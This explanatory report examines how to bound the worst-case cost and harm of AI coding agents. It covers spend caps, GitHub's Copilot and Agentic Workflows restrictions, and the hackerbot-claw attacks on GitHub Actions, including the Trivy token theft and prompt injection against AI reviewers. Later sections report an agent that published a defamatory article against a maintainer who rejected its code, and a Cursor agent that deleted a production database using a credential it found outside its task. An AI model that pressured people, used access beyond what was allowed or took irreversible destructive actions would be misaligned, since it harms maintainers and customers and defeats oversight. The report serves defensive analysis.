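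By default, each program using TokenOps reads its own copy of the total and updates the shared record after the call. This is fast, but agents in separate programs can briefly work from old figures. A stricter setting reads the shared record before every call, which adds a short network delay. Microsoft reports that, in 27 trials, TokenOps reduced the average cost of a run from $0.068 with no controls to $0.014. That is a useful saving, but a lower average is weak evidence about the worst case.

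### Spend limits at the model providers

A monthly ceiling that relies on late billing data can't stop a runaway run, because the total is known only after the run has finished. Microsoft built TokenOps partly because it considers this true of monthly ceilings in general, but a ceiling that takes effect within minutes can stop a run lasting hours or days. A harder problem to fix is that a monthly ceiling covers all of an operator's work. If the ceiling is $1,000, a single run that should cost $2 can use the whole amount before anything stops it.

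Khan lists OpenAI's spending limits for organisations, Anthropic's spending limits for workspaces, and AWS tools that can cut off access when spending passes a threshold. Code on the agent's side can't bypass these limits, so Khan considers them stronger than limits inside the agent's own software. But they don't divide a budget among the agents in a run, and none covers spending across several providers. They can also act late, as AWS Budgets does. To use any of these limits in a worst-case bound, an operator needs to know whether it blocks requests or only sends a warning, and how quickly it acts.

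Google lets customers set a monthly spending limit for each project that uses its Gemini models through AI Studio. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, the limit takes effect after about ten minutes, and customers must pay for any excess charges in the meantime. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported $200 in charges within 20 minutes. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would cost $100.

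Google also caps what each account can spend, but an operator can't treat that cap as fixed. In June 2026, the cap was $250 in the lowest paid tier, according to a copy of Google's billing page by Tech Dev Notes (2026). An account could qualify for a cap of $2,000 after $100 in payments and three days. The highest tier allowed $20,000 to more than $100,000.

Google Cloud has a separate spending cap, which covers one service in one project. IT Brief UK reports that Google intends the cap to take effect within minutes for AI services, although fixed commitments are still charged. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the cap resets at the start of each budget period, usually the first of the month, and access to the service returns automatically. An agent that hits its cap on 31 October and keeps retrying can therefore start spending again on 1 November without anyone's approval.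 A weekly ceiling that resets at midnight on Sunday has the same weakness, but with a monthly cap the agent can spend a full month's allowance on each side of the reset.

One customer claims that Google's cap failed by much more than ten minutes. In *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a post on Google's developer forum, the customer describes setting an €8 cap and trying a preview of a research agent. The agent reported an error and showed no charges. Four days later, the customer received an email about the cap and found a €138 debt. The billing page showed more than 26 million input tokens, which the customer attributed to a 92-hour loop. Google refunded part of the money.

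The post is one person's account, and the explanation is partly a guess. If the account is accurate, the published delay can't explain the bill. Spending €138 evenly over 92 hours comes to €1.50 an hour, so ten minutes of extra spending would have cost €0.25. The customer suspected that all the charges had arrived at once. That could happen if the provider counted a whole research job as one request and charged for it only at the end. In that case *c* would be the cost of the entire job, and the formula would give no useful bound unless something else limited the cost of a single job.

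## Two GitHub designs for agents that propose code changes

A spend ceiling limits an agent's bill but not the code it writes. Two GitHub systems also restrict the code. Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent, takes a task from a developer, works on it alone and proposes the result in a pull request. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets a project run an agent such as Claude, Codex or Copilot inside GitHub Actions, the service that runs CI workflows. The project can schedule the agent to run every night, for example.

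Copilot cloud agent can push code to GitHub while it works, but only to one branch. An agent in Agentic Workflows can't write to GitHub. It records its proposed changes, and a separate job checks them and makes them after the agent has stopped.

### What each Copilot restriction prevents

The example agent works in its own fork, whereas Copilot cloud agent works inside the original repository, so GitHub has to limit what it can do there. Only users with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else, so a stranger can't assign it work or slip instructions into a pull request discussion. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments in an issue, which a maintainer might not notice before assigning the issue. Malicious instructions can still reach the agent through visible text or the files it reads, so the restrictions on what it can write have to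 hold even if an attacker controls the model.

For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name starts with "copilot/", and the agent can push only to that branch. This prevents it from changing the main branch or a colleague's unfinished work. But if a developer mentions the agent on an existing pull request, the agent gains write access to that pull request's branch, which may contain a person's commits. The agent also can't run Git commands directly and can make only simple pushes. With the full push command, it might delete a branch or overwrite the branch's history.

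The agent's pull request starts as a draft, which nobody can merge, and the agent can't mark it as ready for review. A person therefore decides when the change deserves other reviewers' time. The agent can't approve the pull request, so it can't provide a review that the project's rules require. It can't merge the pull request either, which keeps unread code out of the original.

CI workflows don't run on the agent's changes until someone with write access approves the run, as with pull requests from a fork. Workflows may have access to secrets and permission to change the repository, and attackers have used them to do damage before any merge. Requiring approval gives a person a chance to read the code before it can use those privileges.

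When a project requires one approval, the last restriction prevents the person who assigned the task from providing it. Otherwise a developer, or anyone who took over the developer's account, could have Copilot write a change, approve it as though a colleague had written it, and merge it alone. The restriction has no effect in a project that requires no approvals, where one person can assign the task, mark the draft as ready and merge it.

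GitHub also runs automated checks on the agent's code for security flaws, exposed passwords and newly added packages with known vulnerabilities, and a separate AI reviewer comments on the change. According to GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026), the checks are on by default, but a repository administrator can turn off any that take too long. When a check finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it. The checks should make ordinary mistakes less common, but they don't bound the worst case, because an agent under an attacker's control may not try to fix the problems they find.

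GitHub doesn't pass a project's GitHub Actions secrets to the agent's sessions, and a firewall restricts the agent's internet access. The agent can still read the project's code, and anything it pushes to a public repository is public immediately.

Companies on Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans have to turn the agent on before anyone can use it, but GitHub turns it on by default for individuals with paid plans. An individual who works alone is also less likely to have a second person to approve the agent's changes.

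### One pull request through Agentic Workflows

GitHub's engineers designed Agentic Workflows for something close to the worst case. In *Under the hood*, they assume that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels and abuse the channels it has.

Suppose a project runs an agent every night to repair failing tests, and the agent finds a function that mishandles leap years. Its fix goes through these stages:

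1. Before any run, the workflow's author lists the kinds of write that the agent may request, such as up to three pull requests. A compiler turns the author's file into a GitHub Action with fixed permissions and network access.
2. GitHub starts a virtual machine and runs the agent in a container, a closed environment inside that machine. The agent reads the repository and its issues through a read-only connection.
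3. The agent corrects the function in its local copy, commits the change there and requests a pull request. The system stores the request and returns an identifier, which confirms only that it has recorded the request.
4. The agent stops.
5. Programs check the type and number of requests, the files changed and the accompanying text.
6. A separate job with write permission creates a branch and opens a draft pull request.
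7. The draft waits for a person. CI doesn't run on it by default.

The file check in stage 5 refuses changes to three groups of files unless the author has allowed them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists these as dependency files, such as package.json, which determine what outside code a project installs; instruction files for AI agents; and repository settings, including everything in the .github folder. The leap-year fix changes one ordinary source file, so it passes. If the agent had also edited its own workflow to allow 100 pull requests a night, the check would have refused the pull request. For a stricter check, the author can list the only files the agent may change.

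The text check removes unwanted web addresses and anything that looks like a secret. GitHub describes these checks as deterministic, meaning they follow fixed rules and always treat the same text the same way. An attacker can't persuade them to make an exception, as might be possible with a model, but can look for something the rules don't cover. The checks might miss a password written backwards. They might also miss a leap-year fix that works for every year except 2100, because nothing in its text looks suspicious.

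### Keeping secrets away from the agent

The text check is only a second line of defence, because the agent shouldn't have any secrets to disclose. In an ordinary GitHub Action, every process on the virtual machine can read the tokens in the machine's configuration files and environment variables. An agent that followed planted instructions could collect those tokens and send them to a website or hide them in a public issue.

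Agentic Workflows keeps the tokens in containers separate from the agent's. The agent sends requests to a paid model through a proxy that holds the model provider's token, and a gateway holds the credentials for its other tools. An attacker who controls the agent can use these connections during the run but cannot copy the tokens and use them elsewhere.

Coding agents also need the compilers and other programs on the machine. Copying all of them into the container would have duplicated a lot of existing setup, so GitHub gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. This hides a secret only if it is in one of the covered folders.

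Dividing the work between the agent and a more privileged job creates a further risk, because the agent could ask that job to attach a file that the agent cannot open itself. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the system prevents this for files attached to issues by having a component without special access read the file and put its contents into the request. The privileged job receives only the contents, so it never opens a path the agent chose. The system also rejects folders such as .ssh, where people keep login keys, and links to other files.

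The agent's internet traffic passes through a firewall that permits only destinations on an allowlist. This prevents the agent from sending a private project's code to an arbitrary server, but the agent could still disclose the code through a permitted site that accepts uploads or through the pull request. A pull request can make private code public if the workflow's author configures it to run in a private repository and open pull requests in a public one.

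### Counting the permitted writes

GitHub limits the number of writes partly because an agent could overwhelm maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests. Each limit applies to one kind of write in one run. A workflow that uses the default settings can open one pull request or post one comment per run, provided that its author has declared that kind of write. The total is then:

- maximum writes per run = sum of the limits on all permitted kinds

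An author can easily underestimate this total. The default limit on adding labels is five calls, but each call can add ten labels, so a run can add 50. A workflow that declares no writes can still create one issue unless the author turns off this default. If the system cannot open a pull request, it creates an issue instead by default. Another setting collects a day's reports in one issue by posting later reports as comments. These don't count towards the limit on issues, so a limit of one issue may allow more than one post.

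The limits also reset with each run. GitHub's sample settings allow three pull requests per run and close each one after 14 days. An agent that ran nightly with those settings could have up to 42 pull requests open at once.

*Safe Outputs* mentions a separate daily spending limit that can stop an agent from starting. It is measured in AI Credits, the unit in which GitHub charges for its AI services. If nothing checks spending again during the run, spending could exceed the limit by the cost of a whole run, or of several if they started together.

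### What a subverted model could still write

Suppose an attacker controls everything the model produces. With the default settings, Copilot cloud agent could push any code to its branch and put misleading text in its draft pull request. GitHub's list of restrictions doesn't include a limit on the number of pushes. An agent in Agentic Workflows that is allowed to open three pull requests could put harmful code in all three, as long as it avoided the protected files. It might also create an issue if a pull request failed.

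To do more, the attacker would need one of these protections to fail:

| Further harm | Copilot cloud agent | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing changes to CI workflows | None: the agent can already do this | The check on protected files |
| Changing another branch | GitHub's restriction on pushes | The job that carries out requests, or the isolation of its token |
| Merging harmful code | GitHub's ban on merging by the agent, or human review | The job that carries out requests, or human review |
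| Running code in CI | The approval requirement, or the person who approves the run | The default that leaves CI off, or the person who starts it |
| Disclosing the project's stored secrets | GitHub's separation of those secrets from the agent's session | The containers, proxy or gateway |

In Agentic Workflows, the job that carries out requests needs write access to the repository's contents to open a pull request, and the same access would let it push to an unprotected main branch. The agent never holds the credential for this access, but a fault in the job's code could let a malicious request misuse it. The project can add an independent barrier by requiring a person's approval for every change to main. Copilot cloud agent must also obey such rules, so the same precaution protects against a fault in GitHub's restriction on its pushes.

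Agentic Workflows sets the tighter bound on harm if the workflow's author chooses the settings well. It can count and inspect all requested writes before making any, and it can refuse changes to whole groups of files. But it supports dozens of kinds of write, each with its own options, so there are many ways to permit more than intended. Copilot cloud agent sets a looser bound on what goes into its branch, but it has fewer settings to get wrong.

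In both systems, the limits on code don't cap the cost of reviewing it. GitHub estimates that its more thorough "Balanced" AI review typically uses between $0.25 and $5 in credits. A project can have every draft reviewed again after each push. If a subverted Copilot agent pushed 100 times, the reviews could cost $500 at the top of that range. GitHub blocks further reviews when the budget that pays for them runs out, so the worst case again depends on a spend ceiling.

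### Running CI without a person's approval

In March 2026 GitHub gave repository administrators the option to run CI workflows on Copilot's changes immediately. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for a person to approve them delays test results and slows validation of the agent's work. This is a reasonable concern, especially for projects with tests that run only in CI. For others the gain may be small, because the agent already runs the project's tests in its own environment before requesting a review.

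The option weakens both the single-branch restriction and the wait for approval. The agent's own credential remains limited, but a workflow can have a more powerful one. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its Actions secrets. Code on the agent's branch could then use the workflow's credential to change main without a merge. To calculate the new worst case, an administrator would need to list everything the project's workflows can do. Even that list might be incomplete, because the agent can propose changes to the workflow files.

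Approval was still the default in September 2026, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.

Agentic Workflows has similar options. An author can supply an extra token for pushing an empty commit, which starts CI on the agent's pull request. Another option lets the agent request approval of a workflow run that is waiting for a person. The default limit is one approval per run, but in the worst case the agent would use it on a workflow that runs the agent's own code.

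### Merging and approving without a person

An experimental option in Agentic Workflows lets the agent request a merge if the workflow's author declares the option. A separate job then merges the pull request if it passes the project's "policy gates", with a default limit of one merge per run. This could save a maintainer some work on simple changes, such as spelling corrections in documentation.

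*Safe Outputs* says that the review requirements depend on the configuration. If the gates include a person's approval, the job only carries out a decision someone has already made. If they require only passing tests, a subverted agent needs only to write harmful code that passes them. A limit of one merge per run then gives little protection, because one merge can do all the damage.

Copilot can also replace some of the human review. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer, a separate tool from Copilot cloud agent, submit approvals that count towards the number a project requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. GitHub's documentation still listed it as off by default in October, and GitHub's November list of changes, *Copilot code review* (2026), announced no change to that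 default.

GitHub says the reviewer's assessment shows at a glance whether the reviewer rates a pull request as ready. Anthropic, which launched a similar product called Claude Ship in November 2026, has given a stronger reason for automated approval. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that Claude writes most of the code on Anthropic's Claude Code team, and that Anthropic says approval had become the bottleneck. The number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled from June to September, while the share it later reversed fell by over 40%.

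Those figures come from Anthropic, and nobody has checked them independently. They also don't show that teams merged fewer bad changes. If a team merges twice as many changes and the share it reverses falls by 40%, the number of reversals still rises by 20%.

In a project that requires one approval, Copilot's approvals could let a developer merge an agent's code without a second person reviewing it. A developer who assigns a task to Copilot cloud agent can't approve the result, but the AI reviewer can, and the developer can then mark the draft as ready and merge it. GitHub's announcement makes no exception for code written by Copilot, and GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to Copilot cloud agent's pull requests five days earlier.

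With Claude Ship, a change can go from pull request to merged code with no human involvement if the team uses a suitable approval policy and GitHub's auto-merge feature. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) says that Anthropic advises most customers to start in an observe-only mode, and that teams can require a person's approval for particular kinds of change.

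AI reviewers still miss many faults. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. At a budget of $3 a review, the two models together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). A reviewer that misses a third of critical bugs does not limit the worst-case harm, and an attacker could keep revising a harmful change until it passed. AI review may still reduce expected harm, since people miss bugs too.

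GitHub does include some protection. Any new commit cancels Copilot's approval, which stops an agent from getting harmless code approved and then adding something harmful. Administrators can also choose which files Copilot may approve. This matters because Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review. GitHub chose this design so that developers could test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets an agent rewrite the instructions for reviewing its own code. Copilot also skips dependency files such as package.json, where a change can bring in harmful outside code. Administrators who turn on approvals should exclude both instruction files and dependency files.

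Agentic Workflows protects many of the same files, but not all of them. In June 2026, which instruction files it protected depended on the AI system running the agent. An agent running on Copilot couldn't change AGENTS.md by default, but CLAUDE.md was protected only for agents running on Claude. Copilot's reviewer reads both files.

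## Pull requests that did damage before anyone merged them

Anyone who relies on a merge gate assumes that a pull request does nothing until someone merges it. GitHub supports that assumption for Copilot cloud agent by holding CI workflows until a person approves them. Many other workflows start as soon as a stranger opens a pull request, and some have access to powerful credentials.

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw sent pull requests to projects with such workflows, and several of the workflows ran its code. The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used security scanner. An attacker stole a token from the project and used it to delete years of releases.

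### Eight repositories in four days

Pillar Security's *Hackerbot-Claw* dates the account's creation to 20 February. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The agent forked public repositories, modified the forks and opened pull requests. In some projects it also posted a comment to start the workflow.

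Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, count 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. They work at Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets. Their account and Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, cover eight repositories between them:

| Repository | Outcome | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
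| Trivy | Attacker stole a powerful token | Audit and build logs |
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | Workflow ran the code, which sent out a token with write access | Build logs |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | Workflow ran the code | Build logs |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Workflow ran the code, and the attacker added a branch | Datadog's investigation |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Workflow probably ran the code | An unexplained delay of 2 minutes 38 seconds |
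| RustPython, a version of the Python language | Workflow began to run a planted command, which failed | Build log |
| Ambient Code's platform | AI reviewer refused planted instructions | The reviewer's log |
| Datadog's main agent software | AI tool for sorting issues refused planted instructions | Datadog's investigation |

Sources differ on how many of these repositories the attacker compromised, but four is the best-supported count. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, confirms that code ran in Trivy, awesome-go and Akri, and Hamsen and colleagues confirm a fourth case at Datadog. Sharma gives "at least 4", five and "at least 6" in different places. The higher figures would fit if Sharma also counted Microsoft's repository and then RustPython's.

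### How the attacker got into Trivy

Sharma traces the theft to a pull request that hackerbot-claw opened on 28 February, but Trivy's audit logs suggest it happened through an earlier one. Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot* reproduces a timeline that the project's lead maintainer built from those logs. An intruder was already using the stolen token by midday on 27 February, 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request.

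BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* traces the attack to another account, which opened a pull request shortly after midnight that day and closed it 61 seconds later. The attacker probably had the token within nine minutes. The maintainer thinks the same attacker likely controlled both accounts. The earlier date is more convincing because it explains how someone could use the token on 27 February, although the maintainers' original discussion is no longer available.

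The stolen credential was a personal access token, which gives its holder an account's rights until it expires or someone revokes it. The account, aqua-bot, ran automated jobs for Aqua Security, which owns Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later*, at least 33 workflows across the company's projects used the token. One badly configured workflow in one repository therefore exposed many others.

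On 27 and 28 February the attacker published two harmful versions of Trivy's extension for VS Code, a code editor. Both versions started AI agents on developers' own machines and prompted them to collect credentials. Just after midnight on 1 March, a script deleted every Trivy release from 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. Thirteen minutes later the attacker renamed the repository, made it private and put an empty one in its place. Other projects' automated builds failed if they downloaded Trivy from GitHub.

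Aqua restored the repository that evening, and the maintainers found no changes to the source code. But nobody can independently check the original release files any more.

On 19 March, an attacker used access left over from February to publish a harmful version of Trivy itself, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The attacker also redirected all but one of the version labels on trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows. BoostSecurity counted more than 10,000 workflows that referred to trivy-action. The planted code collected passwords and keys, then ran the real scan so users would see the results they expected.

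### What is known about the attacker

Sharma, BoostSecurity and Robert trace accounts but do not name the person behind hackerbot-claw. It is also unclear how much the agent did alone. BoostSecurity reports that the attacker used OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, while Cohen calls the account "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Pillar Security found that the account's profile repository fetched content from a private file on a schedule, which suggests automation, but a person could still have chosen the targets.

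A person may also have prepared the attack in advance. MegaGame10418 had tried a similar technique in January on a test repository belonging to New Relic, a software company. BoostSecurity suspects the repository was a security-training exercise that the attacker may have used for practice.

The account's statements about itself deserve little trust. On 28 February, it left a message in Trivy's repository claiming to have revoked the stolen token to keep the project safe. According to the maintainers' timeline, someone used the token to delete the releases about 20 hours later.

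The March malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group, though Aqua notes that the label could be false. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two alleged members in August. Even if TeamPCP carried out the March attack, someone else may have run hackerbot-claw in February, because criminals trade stolen access. In May, TeamPCP offered to buy access that others had obtained.

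### The access the attacker began with

Anyone with a GitHub account can normally fork a public repository, open a pull request and comment on it. Hackerbot-claw needed only this access to its targets, and the example agent has nearly the same access.

The example agent's limit of three pull requests a run would have prevented a single run from completing the attack on awesome-go, which took six pull requests over 18 hours, with only the last two working. The Trivy theft apparently needed only one, so the limit would not have stopped it. A limit that counts only pull requests also doesn't restrict an agent that can start a workflow by commenting.

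The operator of a well-meaning agent has the same problem. Prompt injection could direct the agent to attack a project, or the agent could cause damage by accident. Suppose it proposes a faulty clean-up script, and the project's workflow runs the script with permission to delete releases. The script could then delete releases even though the agent never had permission to do so. In the notation for worst-case harm, *A* has to include whatever the agent's code could do with the workflow's credentials.

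### Why a workflow may hold secrets

GitHub has two similar triggers for workflows that respond to pull requests. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains the difference.

The ordinary trigger, pull_request, uses the workflow file as it would be after the merge. An outsider who sends a pull request from a fork can therefore rewrite the workflow, so GitHub gives the run a read-only token and withholds the project's other secrets. It may also hold the run until a maintainer approves it.

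The other trigger, pull_request_target, takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, which the outsider can't change. Because GitHub trusts that file, it lets the run use secrets and a token with write access. This is useful for jobs such as labelling new pull requests, and safe as long as the workflow treats the outsider's changes only as data.

A workflow becomes dangerous when its author has it fetch an outsider's code and then build or test it. Authors often do this because their tests need a password, for example to download private packages. The workflow file is still trusted, but it now runs untrusted code that can use any secrets and permissions the workflow has. Trivy and awesome-go both had this flaw.

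Other triggers can create the same vulnerability. At Akri, any GitHub user could make a workflow run a script from a fork by posting a comment. The workflows at Microsoft and Datadog inserted text chosen by an outsider, such as a file name, into a command without treating it as plain text.

Ambient Code's workflow gave an AI reviewer a token with write access and had it read its project instructions from the attacker's fork. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised the planted instructions and warned the maintainers. A setting in the same workflow allowed the reviewer to view and comment on pull requests but not to write files or push code. Sharma gives this setting too little credit in concluding that the model's detection was the only defence that held in the whole campaign.

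A list of permitted tools is better suited to a worst-case bound than the model's own resistance to prompt injection. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of at least one successful injection against Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure was 58.4% with ten attempts. Newer models may resist better, but the list limits the harm even when the model is fooled.

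### Settings that close the route

Projects are safest when they use the ordinary trigger for any job that runs outsiders' code and keep jobs that need secrets separate. If a project must have a privileged workflow, that workflow should never execute anything an outsider submits. If a comment can start the workflow, it should first check that the commenter belongs to the project.

GitHub made several of these mistakes harder in 2026:

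- In June, GitHub (2026) changed the standard step for fetching code so that it refuses common ways of fetching a fork's code in privileged workflows. The change doesn't cover workflows started by comments, so it would not have protected Akri. Authors can also turn it off or fetch the code by another method.
- Later that month, GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) closed an indirect route. Workflows that outsiders could start had been able to save files in a shared cache, and a more trusted workflow might later load and run them.
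- GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a default block on the privileged trigger in public repositories. Private repositories are unaffected, and owners can still allow the trigger through a policy.

According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, a central policy can also override a misconfigured workflow file. This helps an organisation with thousands of repositories, where somebody will eventually make a mistake.

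Robinson (2026) advises projects to require a maintainer's approval before running workflows for outside contributors. The advice appears in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, which the Open Source Security Foundation issued during the campaign. Approval is worth having, but GitHub lists it among the protections on the ordinary trigger, so it may not stop workflows that use the privileged trigger.

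GitHub also holds some runs automatically (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*). These holds may stop many attacks, but a worst-case bound must allow for harmful runs that don't look suspicious.

The attack on Datadog shows how little time a person has to react. Datadog's monitoring system raised an alert 33 seconds after hackerbot-claw's first pull request, but the workflow had already tried to run the planted command 16 seconds earlier. That attempt failed, but the second worked, and the attacker pushed a commit to Datadog's repository a little over two minutes after opening the pull request.

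The damage ended there because Datadog had planned for a workflow to go wrong. The stolen access included permission to write code, but Datadog required a pull request for any change to the main branch and restricted changes to version labels. It also blocked workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The attacker created only one extra branch containing a harmless commit, and the workflow had no critical secrets to steal.

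### A push to a public fork is publication

An agent can also disclose data by pushing it to a public fork, even if it never opens a pull request or runs any code in the original project. BoostSecurity's monitoring software flagged activity in hackerbot-claw's forks while the attacker was still preparing. Someone looking for leaked passwords could watch forks in the same way.

Deleting a fork may not remove its commits, according to GitHub's documentation on forks. In the Trivy investigation, BoostSecurity retrieved the attacker's commit through another fork of Trivy, even though MegaGame10418's account and pull request were gone and Aqua had made the original repository private. It also recovered a deleted script that the attacker had stored separately on GitHub.

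Replacing a leaked password or token works because it makes every copy of the old one useless, including copies nobody knows about. Deleting the commit is still worthwhile, but it doesn't disable copies made elsewhere.

Revoking a stolen token quickly also matters. In the Trivy case, about eleven and a half hours passed between the probable theft and the first recorded misuse. Revoking the token that morning would have prevented everything in the maintainers' timeline after the theft.

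The replacement also has to be complete. Aqua replaced credentials on 1 March but later found that it had missed some, which let the attacker back in on 19 March. BoostSecurity suspected at the time that Aqua had never replaced the original token. Either way, a credential still worked more than two weeks after Aqua knew of the attack. The attacker returned on 22 March and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. An operator should assume that an attacker has used a stolen token to obtain other credentials, and should replace every credential that token could reach.

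Some data, such as a customer's medical history, can't be replaced once it leaks. Because the example agent has no limit on what it may read, in the worst case it discloses everything it can read. Removing its permission to open pull requests wouldn't change that.

### When "it can only open a pull request" is a sound bound

The claim is sound if the agent can affect the original project only by asking people to read something. That depends on settings on both sides:

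| Condition | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| The agent's credentials can write only to its own fork, apart from opening pull requests and comments | Operator |
| The agent can't read other credentials or data that must stay private | Operator |
| The fork holds no secrets, and its own workflows are off | Operator |
| The agent can send pull requests and comments only to chosen repositories, with a limit on each | Operator |
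| Workflows that outsiders can start never run their code, or insert their text into commands, while holding secrets or write access | Repository's owner |
| Rules on branches and version labels apply to the project's own workflow tokens | Repository's owner |
| Machines that run outside code can't reach internal systems and aren't reused | Repository's owner, or GitHub for machines it supplies |
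| AI tools that read pull requests can do only what their task requires | Repository's owner |

The fifth condition failed at both Trivy and Datadog, but at Datadog the sixth limited the damage. If all eight conditions hold, an unmerged pull request can still waste maintainers' time, use some of the project's computing capacity and publish unwelcome text, but it can't change the original code.

The operator has to enforce the first four outside the model and can't enforce the others. The operator can check some of those others before sending an agent to a public project, because anyone can read the project's workflow files. BoostSecurity's scanning tool, part of which is free, identified the flaw in Trivy's workflows on 29 November 2025, three months before the attack. But a scan may not show what a stored token can do or which rules the organisation enforces, and the owner can add a new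 workflow the next day.

An operator who wants to rely on the bound should therefore ask each project's owner about those settings and limit the agent to projects whose owners have confirmed them. For any other project, the operator should list the credentials of every workflow that the agent's pull requests or comments can start along with the agent's own. If nobody outside the project knows what those credentials allow, the operator has no figure for the worst case.

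## Harm by routes that no limit covered

In February 2026 a volunteer at matplotlib, a Python charting library, rejected a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent's account then published an article attacking him. None of the agent's code entered matplotlib, and publishing the article required no special access to the project.

### The matplotlib article

The agent used a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun to open pull request 31132. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the change as a minor speed improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, closed the request. The project requires a person to take part in any new contribution and be able to show that they understand it. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of Shambaugh's first post, matplotlib adopted this policy because a surge of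 poor code from AI tools was straining its reviewers.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh adds that he had prepared this issue for beginners. Writing it up took him longer than making the change would have, but a newcomer could learn from it and perhaps stay with the project. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have merged the code from anyone.

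The agent replied with a comment that linked to an article of about 1,100 words on its own website. The article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy, drew on his past contributions and on personal information from the wider internet, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later posted an apology but left the article up.

The agent's code was not merged, although the article was partly an attack on the requirement for human approval. Shambaugh saw the article as the agent's attempt to bully its way into the software by damaging the reputation of the person who decided what was merged. He didn't give way, but in another case a maintainer of Anaconda, a Linux installer, did.

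### What the operator had set up

The operator came forward anonymously about a week later. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's post containing the operator's statement. The operator called the project a social experiment and said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, to keep it from leaking the operator's personal data.

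That precaution was sensible, but it protected only the operator. The agent could still use public information to write about anyone else. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which would have made it harder for any of them to notice a problem.

The operator had told the agent to keep a blog, because reading it was easier than receiving messages. A private log would have served the same purpose without giving the agent a public audience. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the article drew complaints, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

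The agent also had a file of instructions about its character. The instructions were to champion free speech and not back down, but their "only real rule" began with "Don't be an asshole." That rule didn't prevent the article. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

### How much the agent did alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

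Part of his evidence is a record of the account's activity on GitHub, which he describes in another post reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the article eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but weaker evidence that nobody told the software what to write, since someone could have given that instruction in one short message.

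The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before it appeared, but nobody can verify this. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but probably with a "not" left out, since there are denials on either side of it. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but that a person could also easily prompt one to do it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* also warned that people were overhyping such agents, and noted that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from humans.

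If the agent acted alone, its operator could have prevented the article by restricting its accounts. But if the operator wanted the article, they could have lifted those restrictions, so only GitHub or another outside party could have imposed an effective limit.

### A token for web domains that could delete a database

MJ Rathbun used accounts that its operator had given it. On 24 April 2026, another agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, using a credential that nobody had meant it to have.

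The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Railway, which hosted the company's database, confirmed the central facts in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It encountered a credential problem while working in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes, and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway.

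The agent looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which held live customer data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full access to the company's Railway account. Railway deleted the volume at once and offered no way to undo the deletion. A customer deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to cancel.

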